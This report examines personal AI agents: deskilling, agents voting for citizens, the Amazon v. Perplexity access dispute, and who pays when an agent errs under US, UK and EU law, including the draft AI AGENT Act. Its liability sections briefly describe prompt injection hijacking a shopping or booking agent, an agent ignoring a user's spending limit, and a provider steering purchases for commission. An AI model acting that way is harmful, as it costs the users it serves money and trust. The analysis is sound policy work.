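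People may also lose skills. The best comparison comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had adopted AI to find growths called adenomas. Before the centres adopted it, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found them in 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

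Forgetting how to compare electricity tariffs is less serious than missing an adenoma. But someone who no longer knows what a normal price looks like can't tell when her agent has chosen badly, and she may not be able to manage without it. She could reduce the risk by choosing for herself now and then, and for the decisions that matter most to her.

Agents may also narrow people's choices by inferring what they want from what they did before. Shahidi and colleagues describe a house-hunting agent that detects that its user keeps choosing homes with big windows near parks, helping her understand her priorities. That could be very useful, because home buyers care about dozens of things and can't easily list them. But past choices also reflect the limits people faced at the time. A woman who bought the cheapest food for ten years because she was broke may want something better after a pay rise,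 and an agent that shows her only the cheapest food gives her no chance to show that. Each purchase it makes then looks like more evidence that she prefers cheap food.

An agent could instead tell her what it has inferred, let her correct it, and sometimes include an option that doesn't fit the pattern. Krier agrees that an agent should change as its user does, but one of Krier's examples shows how hard that could be. A health insurer's agent offers a discount if the user lets her own agent discourage her from buying sugary food. She agrees, but a year later she may struggle to say which of her shopping habits are hers and which are the insurer's.

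### Agents as citizens' representatives

Krier would also use agents in politics. Citizens vote every few years for representatives who can't know what thousands of constituents think about each issue. An agent acting on its user's values could comment on every planning proposal, pass her vote on technical matters to someone she trusts, and look for compromises with millions of other agents. To stop money from deciding everything, Krier would keep market bargaining separate from democratic decisions, where everyone's agent would have equal weight.

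Reisman and Whitt support agents that help people deal with government and choose what news they see. They also argue that no single company can align an AI with a whole society, because its communities disagree. They would rather have many agents, each loyal to its own user or community, negotiate with one another. But they warn against letting agents replace the conversations in which people build trust and work out their values.

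Nobody seems to have published a trial in which personal agents cast binding votes for people. The closest evidence is on whether a model can predict its user's answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents matched their subjects' answers on about 69% of questions in a large social survey. The subjects repeated their own answers only 81% of the time two weeks later, so the agents did fairly well, though they still got about three in ten questions wrong.

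If those errors were random, many would cancel out across a large population. Errors that favored one side would be much more serious, and they are quite possible if most agents run on a few companies' models. Suppose 52% of voters support a measure and 48% oppose it. If agents wrongly recorded one in twenty supporters as opponents and made no other mistakes, the measure would lose by 49.4% to 50.6%.

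Governments would also have to know that each agent represented a real person. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software, years before language models could have made each one different.

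Krier acknowledges that agents could let residents block new housing more effectively than ever, and treats this as a problem of designing the right rules. A deeper objection is that people often don't have an opinion until they have talked about an issue. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues used AI as a mediator instead. People in Britain wrote down their views on political questions, and a model drafted a group statement, then revised it after the participants criticised it. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. An agent that voted based on its user's earlier opinions would have missed that change.

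## May a website refuse a user's agent?

An agent can run errands only on websites that let it in. In the United States, a website may try to block agents and may ban them in its terms of service. But in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon probably can't use anti-hacking law against an agent that works through a customer's own browser. Amazon has since turned to contract law, and whether sites should have to admit their customers' agents is still an open question.

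### How websites keep agents out

The mildest way for a site to refuse an agent is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of the site automated programs should stay out of. Obeying it is voluntary. The standard was written for crawlers, which go from page to page collecting content. AI companies and site owners disagree about whether it also covers an agent that opens one page because its user asked. According to Perplexity's documentation, its tool for such requests generally ignores the file.

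Sites can also try to detect agents. They check the *user-agent string*, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself, and look for suspicious network addresses or requests that arrive faster than a person could click. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, offers a free test called Turnstile that screens out bots. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which bots soon get around each new defense. Agents can now avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away.

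Some defenses mislead bots instead of stopping them. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads crawlers that ignore a site's crawling rules into a maze of AI-generated pages. If a site misidentified a user's agent as one of these crawlers, the agent could waste time there, and its user might never learn why it failed.

Websites can use their terms of service to pressure users not to use agents. Amazon, WhatsApp and *The New York Times* restrict automated access in theirs, and the head of product at X has threatened to ban people who experiment with OpenClaw-style agents on the site. A site can also sue if these measures fail.

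### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet's agent, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued on November 4, 2025. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

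Amazon relied on the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and on its California counterpart. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order banned Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had its users' permission to use their Facebook accounts but kept using them after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put Chesney's order on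 hold a week later, before it took effect.

On August 4, three appeals judges threw the injunction out. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out step by step. Suppose the woman with the broken washing machine asks Comet to find a new one on Amazon:

1. The browser on her laptop requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
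2. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The agent clicks it, and her browser sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read that word as referring to a person. Judge Milan Smith wrote that however advanced Comet's agent is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The woman is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the agent's help. Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's computers by receiving her screenshots and sending back instructions.

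The judges added that the CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts should resolve its ambiguities against liability. If Perplexity's access were illegal, its users might be criminally liable for helping. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

Amazon also failed to meet the other requirements for an injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the court found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited and its complaint about a worse shopping experience abstract, because customers who chose to use the agent would blame the agent for it. The court also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

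The weakest step is the inference from "the agent is a tool" to "Perplexity didn't use the tool." Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers actively direct the agent inside customers' accounts, and choosing every click is a large contribution. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, predicts that courts will have to look closely at how much each provider does, and that at some undefined point the law will treat the provider as the one acting. He also points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against the maker of ticket-buying software, even though, in his reading of the unclear facts, ticket brokers ran the software themselves.

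Yona (2026) reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling leaves open

The court decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under two hacking laws. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

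A court could treat an agent that runs in the cloud differently. Some agents, including one that OpenAI released in 2025, operate a browser on the provider's computers, so those computers do contact the shop. The woman could buy the same washing machine through either kind of agent, but only the provider whose agent runs in her own browser would clearly benefit from the ruling. This gives companies a legal reason to put agents in the user's browser. That isn't always safer for her, because a hijacked agent there may be able to reach her other accounts, while a cloud browser could be logged in to the shop alone.

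In a footnote, the court also wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data from a website probably didn't violate the CFAA, but a lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ. However, hiQ had collected data in bulk and used fake profiles, which is very different from a customer buying a washing machine.

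If the customer is the one who accesses the site, she may also be the one who breaks the contract. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users. Suing paying customers would be bad publicity, and closing their accounts would be much easier. The threat of losing an account with years of orders and digital purchases may be enough to stop someone from using an agent. Amazon could also accuse Perplexity of causing its customers to break their agreements.

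Another old claim, *trespass to chattels*, covers interference with someone's property. In 2000 a court used it to stop Bidder's Edge, an auction search company, from crawling eBay, where its crawler produced about 1.5% of daily traffic. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court rejected a similar claim over mass emails because they hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's computers. To use this claim against unwanted agents, a shop would therefore need evidence that they were straining its servers.

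On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If Amazon can show that Comet works differently from the court's description, it could reopen much of the argument, because the ruling depends on that description.

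### Where retailers stood in 2026

The evening before that filing, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage but can't see them.

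Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. In January 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that the shops could opt out.

Other large sellers have mostly tried to control how agents come in.

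| Seller | Known position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Agreed to sell through ChatGPT | October 2025 |
| Target, Wayfair and Etsy | Backed a Google protocol for agents' purchases | January 2026 |
| Shopify | Added a notice to its merchants' robots.txt files against agents that pay without a final review | July 2025 |
| eBay | Banned agents that order without human review, unless eBay permits them | February 2026 |
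| Amazon | Blocked Muse and continued to sue Perplexity | September 2026 |

These positions may have changed since the dates shown. None of them guarantees access for whatever agent a customer chooses. Shopify helped develop Google's protocol, so its notice is better read as requiring agents to use an approved route than as opposing them. A customer of a large AI company may hardly notice this restriction, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no partnership with a retailer such as Walmart, so their agent may be refused.

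### Three principles for access

Pattison and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide this question openly instead of leaving it to private deals and old laws. Writing on July 16, 2026, less than three weeks before the appeal ruling, they read the March injunction as a sign that agents would need permission from both the user and the platform. The appeals court found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it never had to decide whose permission counts.

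Their first principle, *delegation*, is that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. An obvious objection is that streaming companies are allowed to stop customers from lending their passwords to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets for free something he might otherwise have paid for, while an agent would never have been a customer. The company behind the agent may still benefit from the access, though, by earning a commission or learning from what the agent sees. Pattison and colleagues would say that an agent that collects training data while shopping exceeds its user's authority, but a shop would have trouble detecting this.

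*Transparency* applies to both platforms and agents. Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and show that somebody authorized them. On pages that anyone may read anonymously, an agent could prove that it has a user without naming her. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could already treat some secret blocking as deception, for instance if a customer pays for a subscription without knowing that it won't work with her agent.

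Under *proportional restriction*, a platform may restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm. The restriction must help prevent that harm, no milder measure would work, and it must do no more harm than good. A shop worried that agents will buy up a limited-edition shoe could not ban them, because a limit of one pair per customer would solve the problem. A support group for bereaved parents could reasonably keep all agents out. A platform could not restrict agents to protect its own agent from competition.

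Both sides in the Amazon case fall short of these principles. Perplexity didn't identify its agent, and Amazon wanted to exclude it altogether. Each has a reason to wait for the other, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and a shop can't make exceptions for good agents if it can't recognize them. A law would probably have to introduce the two duties together. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which the next section covers, includes a right of delegation.

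### The case for refusing agents

Platforms base their case on ownership. Amazon pays for its servers, and US competition law generally doesn't require a company to help its rivals, as the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Hendrickson compares agents to food delivery apps, which need to cooperate with restaurants. The comparison has some force, since California banned delivery apps from listing restaurants without their agreement after restaurants complained about wrong menus and cold food. But a diner who sends her brother to pick up a meal doesn't need the restaurant's consent, and an agent that places one order for one customer is at least as much like the brother as like a delivery app. Pattison and colleagues add that people are already free to choose their own browsers, screen readers and ad blockers. They accept that *Trinko* undermines their position under current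 law, so they want new legislation.

The security argument is stronger. An agent inside a customer's account can see her address and order history, and a malicious product page might hijack it. The shop has little control over how well the developer has protected the agent. Still, attack success rates differ so much between agents that a ban on all of them is hard to justify. A shop could admit agents that pass an independent test, and ask the customer to confirm any new delivery address herself. Pattison and colleagues would accept a failed test as evidence of a concrete risk, so a shop could act before a theft occurs.

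Agents also make fraud harder to detect. Shops look for unusual behavior to catch thieves with stolen cards, but they may learn little about a person from an agent's clicks. Signed credentials, like those in the physiotherapy booking, could show that the cardholder approved the purchase. But if shops accepted credentials from only a few large companies, they would solve the fraud problem and close the network to everyone else.

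Serving agents can also be expensive. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times the traffic of a person. If 1,000 shoppers view ten pages each, a shop serves 10,000 pages. If 5% of them switch to agents that each load 200 pages, the total rises to 19,500. It would be better for customers than a ban if the shop limited each agent's rate of requests, or offered an API that returns the price and stock without the photographs.

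Advertising is the hardest point, because ads can't tempt an agent the way they tempt a person, and some agents never load them. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024. Pattison and colleagues answer that ad blockers are legal and that a company has no right to a particular business model. This is convincing for Amazon, which also earns money when an agent buys something, but less so for a site that publishes free washing machine reviews and earns money only from ads. Such sites have survived ad blockers partly because many readers don't use them. If most readers sent agents, the site might have to charge readers or close.

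### Whose bots are these?

Much of the anger at AI traffic is about crawlers that collect training data rather than act for a particular user. At their peak in 2025, these crawlers made up to 32 times as many requests as bots acting for users, according to Cloudflare data that Pattison and colleagues cite. At that ratio, bots acting for users would account for only about 3% of the two groups' combined requests. A site that blocked all AI bots, rather than only training crawlers, would shut out its users' agents for very little further reduction in traffic.

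The gap is probably narrowing, since Cloudflare reported that user-directed crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Its figures cover only websites that use Cloudflare, and they miss agents that look like ordinary browsers, so Comet's shopping trips could be counted as human visits. The Bain estimate suggests that AI assistants still account for a tiny share of retailers' traffic, so server load is a better argument for limiting particular agents than for refusing all of them.

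Site owners have some reason to fear that training crawlers will pose as users' agents. Identification would help, since a site could block any bot that wouldn't show who had sent it. But even an identified agent could pass pages on to its developer, and probably only an audit of the developer would reveal that.

### Paying for pages

Publishers were already losing readers before agents became common. Pew Research Center found in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Agents can reduce readership further, because their users may never see the search page.

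One answer is to license content in bulk. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Meta agreed in 2026 to pay the company up to $50 million a year. AI companies used to want such deals mainly for training data, but they increasingly also pay for current articles that their products look up to answer users' questions. The owner of a small site, such as one about washing machines, lacks the lawyers and famous name that a large publisher can bargain with, and an AI company would hardly notice if the site's content were missing.

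Small sites could charge by the page instead. A scheme that Cloudflare introduced in 2025 lets a site set a price per request. A crawler that requests a page receives a "payment required" message with the price, and can then pay or leave. TollBit runs a marketplace with a similar purpose, and the RSL standard lets publishers state their terms in a form that software can read. Charging readers a cent per article has failed before, partly because deciding whether a page is worth a cent takes more effort than the cent is worth. Pattison and colleagues think agents could make those decisions for people.

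Paying websites for each page an agent reads could be affordable for some errands. A page whose ads bring in $10 per thousand views earns one cent per view. At that price, reading 30 pages of reviews would add 30 cents to the cost of a $430 washing machine, which the buyer might happily pay for good advice. But the provider of a free agent that opened 100 million pages a day would owe $1 million a day. That would give the provider a strong incentive to have the agent read fewer pages or favor free ones, including those that sellers wrote to promote their own products.

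Pay-per-page schemes also depend on agents identifying themselves. An agent in its user's browser can pass as a person and read a page that is free to human readers without paying. If the woman already subscribes to a consumer magazine, the delegation principle suggests that her agent should be able to read it to her at no extra charge. But the magazine could reasonably object if the agent's provider also used the article to answer other people's questions.

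### Does European law give a different answer?

European law gives users stronger rights to share their data but no general right to have an agent shop for them. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on *gatekeepers*, very large platforms that many businesses depend on, including Amazon's marketplace. Customers can authorize a third party to receive their data from a gatekeeper, free of charge and in real time. A shopper in Lyon could therefore have Amazon share her order history with an independent agent, but the rule doesn't cover the agent placing new orders for her.

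The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people similar rights over data from connected products. The owner of an internet-connected washing machine can have the manufacturer send its data to a repair service of her choice, but not to a gatekeeper.

Websites can still use contracts to keep software out. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website against its terms. The EU's highest court held that EU database law didn't prevent such terms where the data had no copyright or special database protection. But competition law may limit dominant companies' ability to exclude software. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta for a policy that would keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. Meta has itself complained about Amazon shutting out Meta's assistants.

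Among EU laws, the banking rules come closest to what Pattison and colleagues want. Under the 2015 payment services directive, a bank must let a licensed company see a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer agrees, even if the bank has no contract with the company. The company must identify itself to the bank. The bank may refuse it access only for justified and documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorized access, and must normally tell the customer why. Similar rules could apply to shops, but the banking rules depend on licensing and supervision, and an OpenClaw owner with a home-made agent would struggle to get a license.

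## What duties should an agent's provider owe, and who pays for its mistakes?

An agent with access to a website can spend its user's money on the wrong thing. In the United States, the user will usually bear the loss at first, and her chance of recovering it depends on why the agent made the mistake. A Senate bill would require agents to be loyal and careful, but it leaves open who pays for their mistakes.

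### What the law expects of a human agent

Suppose the woman with the washing machine asks a human travel agent to book her a hotel. He has *actual authority* to do what she asked and what he can reasonably infer she wants. He can also bind her through *apparent authority* if something she said or did leads the hotel to reasonably believe that he acts for her. If she has told the hotel that he handles her travel, she may have to pay for a suite she privately told him not to book. She can also *ratify* a booking he had no authority to make, for instance by staying in the room.

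In return, he owes her loyalty and care. He can't take a secret commission from the hotel, and if he does, she can claim it from him even if the room was good value. He must also be as competent as an ordinary travel agent, and if he ignores her instructions, he has to compensate her.

The rules on authority carry over to software fairly well. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent made it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, a contract can be formed even if nobody reviewed what the agent did. UETA's drafters had simple ordering programs in mind, but they noted in 1999 that electronic agents might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the rules.

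The duties of loyalty and care are harder to apply to AI agents. As Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and software has no money to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to treat the developer as the user's agent, because a principal must directly control her agent, and users don't control OpenAI or Meta. An AI agent can therefore commit its user to a contract much as a person could, but the user may have nobody to sue for disloyalty.

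### Who pays for the hotel room?

Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. Suppose she usually pays $300 a night, and the agent books two nights at $900 that she can't cancel. The bill is $1,800, which is $1,200 more than she expected. No court seems to have decided such a case, so these are only the likely results under general US rules:

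| Why the agent chose the room | Who probably bears the extra $1,200 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction was vague | The user | Proof that the provider was careless |
| The model ignored her $300 limit | The user at first, then perhaps the provider | A limit that the hotel could see |
| A prompt injection hijacked the agent | The hotel if it planted the text, otherwise unclear | The card issuer treats the payment as unauthorized |
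| The provider earned a commission | The user, unless she can prove deception | A legal duty of loyalty |

Suppose a user asks her agent to book a hotel room without setting a price limit, and it books one at three times what she usually pays. The hotel received an ordinary booking at its advertised price. She could argue that the provider was careless, because a good travel agent who knew her habits would have asked first. But her contract may limit how much she can recover. OpenAI's terms in 2025, for example, limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the past year, whichever was greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

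**Model error.** If she set a limit of $300 and the model misread the price, the agent had no actual authority to spend $900. But she gave it her name and card number, and the hotel couldn't see her limit, so a court might well hold her to the booking. She could escape it if the hotel knew or should have known about the mistake, but that would be hard to show for a $900 room in New York. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate, because the programmer on the winning side hadn't known the other side would be mistaken.

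The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) lets a person cancel some purchases if she makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's software, but it doesn't clearly cover mistakes made by her own software.

The user would be in a much stronger position if her agent had to present a signed mandate, as in the physiotherapy booking, with a limit of $300 a night. The hotel would then know that the agent couldn't agree to $900.

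**Prompt injection.** If the hotel hid an instruction on its page, it got the booking by deception, and she could cancel the contract. If a stranger planted the text, perhaps to earn a referral fee, an innocent hotel that had turned other guests away would have a good case for keeping the money. She could try to recover her loss from the agent's provider by arguing that its defenses were careless, but US courts often refuse to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss.

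At a commission of 15%, the provider earns $270 on this $1,800 booking, compared with $90 on two nights at $300. The larger booking earns the provider an extra $180 and costs the user an extra $1,200. A human agent who did this would owe her the commission and probably her loss. An AI agent's provider may not owe her loyalty, so she might have to prove that it deceived her, for example by falsely advertising its recommendations as unbiased.

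The card issuer has to help only in limited circumstances. US law caps a credit card holder's liability at $50 if another person uses her card without authority and she gets no benefit. The debit card rules don't protect her against payments by someone she gave her card to, even if he spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop his payments.

Both rules concern payments made by a person other than the user. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeals court treated a browser agent as its user's tool under hacking law, which helped the agent get access to Amazon. If courts took the same view of payments, the user would have made the payment herself, so neither rule would protect her and she could have to pay the hotel bill. Warner has urged the Treasury to write clearer rules for agents in finance, according to Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy,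 safety of AI agents*.

### Rights and duties in the AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would create some of the duties that agency law doesn't reliably impose. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and the official record lists no other sponsor. The bill builds on a June 29 discussion draft of the same name, and the wording and deadlines described here come from that draft.

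Under the draft, a user could appoint a *custodial user agent*, software she expressly authorizes to deal with a large platform for her. The authorization would have to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The agent could shop, post and change settings "on the same terms as a user."

Platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to provide an interface for these agents. They could charge for unusually heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. A platform that refused an agent for security reasons would have to explain why and report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agent's provider would have a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. If the platform's own agent had a special interface, competing agents would be entitled to an equivalent one. These rules would cover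 Amazon, but probably not the hotel's own website or the physiotherapy clinic.

An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and use it only for the tasks she delegated, not for advertising, profiling or sale
- avoid benefiting itself at her expense, causing her foreseeable harm, or going against her directions or reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request
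- pass its authority to another company's agent only with her specific permission, and only if that agent has the same duties

These duties could help the user in the hotel example. A $900 booking might go against her reasonable expectations even though she set no limit, and choosing the room for the commission would benefit the agent at her expense. The provider couldn't use its terms of service to avoid either duty.

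Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used the interface. The FTC could let them vouch for their own compliance at first, and it or an independent certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. A certified provider would be presumed to comply unless someone showed otherwise. Someone who runs an agent for herself also counts as a provider, so an OpenClaw owner would have to register, though registering should be much easier than getting a bank-style license.

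The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols, or write model standards where none exist. These would cover how an agent proves its authority, how a user withdraws that authority, and how to keep records that an auditor can check. Platforms would have to publish their interface documentation within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that nothing would require providers to adopt NIST's standards, and suggest making adoption a condition of registration.

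The bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first, so a senator will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Gaps and objections

The bill doesn't settle who would pay for the hotel room. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't cover when an agent legally binds its user or how to divide losses from unauthorized acts. The draft would direct the FTC to form a working group on preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. The group would address only harm to businesses and the government. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no new right to sue.

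The draft also places its main duties on the agent, which can't pay a fine. The agent's provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and a "pattern or practice" of violations would count against the provider. A single $1,200 mistake might therefore have no consequences for the company. Widespread steering could lead to severe penalties, because the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, and the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation. If a scheme cost 10,000 users $60 each, they would lose $600,000 in total, and the provider could in theory be fined over $500 million.

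Another gap, Davis Wright Tremaine observes, is that the bill expects agents to use a special interface and doesn't address an agent that works through the user's own browser as if it were the user. Under the draft, a provider has to register before using that interface, but a browser agent doesn't need it. An agent whose authorization isn't transparent and documented may also fall outside the definition of a custodial user agent and so escape the duties. A platform could still try to block such an agent, but the bill wouldn't protect the user from it.

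In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman supports the aim of Warner's bill but doubts that the technology and institutions are ready. She compares the right to bring one's own agent to the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which made telephone companies let customers attach other companies' devices to the network. But regulators can test whether a telephone works far more easily than they can test whether an agent is loyal. The EU has also had trouble enforcing similar access rules against Apple and Meta.

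Goodman also worries about the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. An administration could therefore pressure the body that decides which agents may use the largest platforms.

Goodman and Davis Wright Tremaine read the bill differently on platforms' own agents. Goodman thinks Amazon would have to make Alexa serve a shopper who chose it, while the law firm describes the bill as based on the assumption that agents come from third parties. The draft's definition seems broad enough to include Alexa, and a separate provision lets the FTC set special terms for platforms' own agents. Clearer wording would help because these agents have the most obvious conflicts of interest.

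No trade association seems to have published a detailed objection to the bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, writing for companies' lawyers, predicts disputes over what counts as equivalent access and asks whether opening platforms to agents would expose the platforms to more attacks. It also expects the bill's limits on data use to strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising and to push providers toward subscriptions or flat fees.

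Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing that state tort law and the FTC's existing powers could already hold companies accountable, but he urged Congress to add strict liability for developers, which doesn't require proof of fault. The hearing was about agents that hack computers, but the choice of liability rule also matters for everyday errors, such as misreading a hotel price. Such errors are rarely reckless, so Hawley's rule would probably leave the user with the loss.

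Strict liability could make the provider pay, if it covered financial losses. If an agent made a $1,200 mistake once in 10,000 bookings, the provider could cover the cost by adding 12 cents to each booking. The provider would also have a reason to reduce the error rate, which it can do far better than any one user. But users would have less reason to give clear instructions. The provider could address this by paying only when the agent broke a stated limit or failed to ask about an unusually large purchase.

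### British and European law

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that use agents to serve customers, "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible" (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, March 9, 2026). The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its global annual turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

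A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travelers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

That principle would help if the hotel's service agent had quoted the wrong price, but not if the user's own agent had chosen the wrong room. The CMA also published research on agents that act for consumers. According to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, this research covers what happens when such an agent makes a mistake or puts commercial incentives first.

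A British user may have a better claim against her agent's provider than an American would. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that sells a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty in its terms. She would still have to prove carelessness, and it is less clear whether the Act would help her if the agent were free. EU rules on digital services cover many services that people get in exchange for personal data. An agent covered by these rules must work as well as its users can reasonably expect, but each country decides when they can claim damages.

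The EU's new product liability rules will apply to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. They cover injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not purely financial losses. A user could therefore have a claim under these rules if an agent deleted the only copy of the family photos, but not if it booked a $900 room by mistake. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI.

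*Agentic AI and consumer protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that existing EU rules offer little guidance on how to divide losses among the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller. It calls on lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made by agents are valid. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) reports that the legal scholar Christoph Busch had asked for the planned act to cover agents explicitly.

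The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations, and neither Parliament nor the member states have taken a position yet. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists agents that act on people's behalf among the problems the act tackles. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect consumers well enough where agents are concerned.

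The American AI AGENT Act draft would ban companies from using personal data for advertising, even with the person's consent. This is stricter than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows such use if the person freely consents. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, such as refusing a loan. That rule mainly protects people from decisions that organizations make about them, so it is poorly suited to cases where a user's own agent decides for her.

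### Can the law define and check loyalty?

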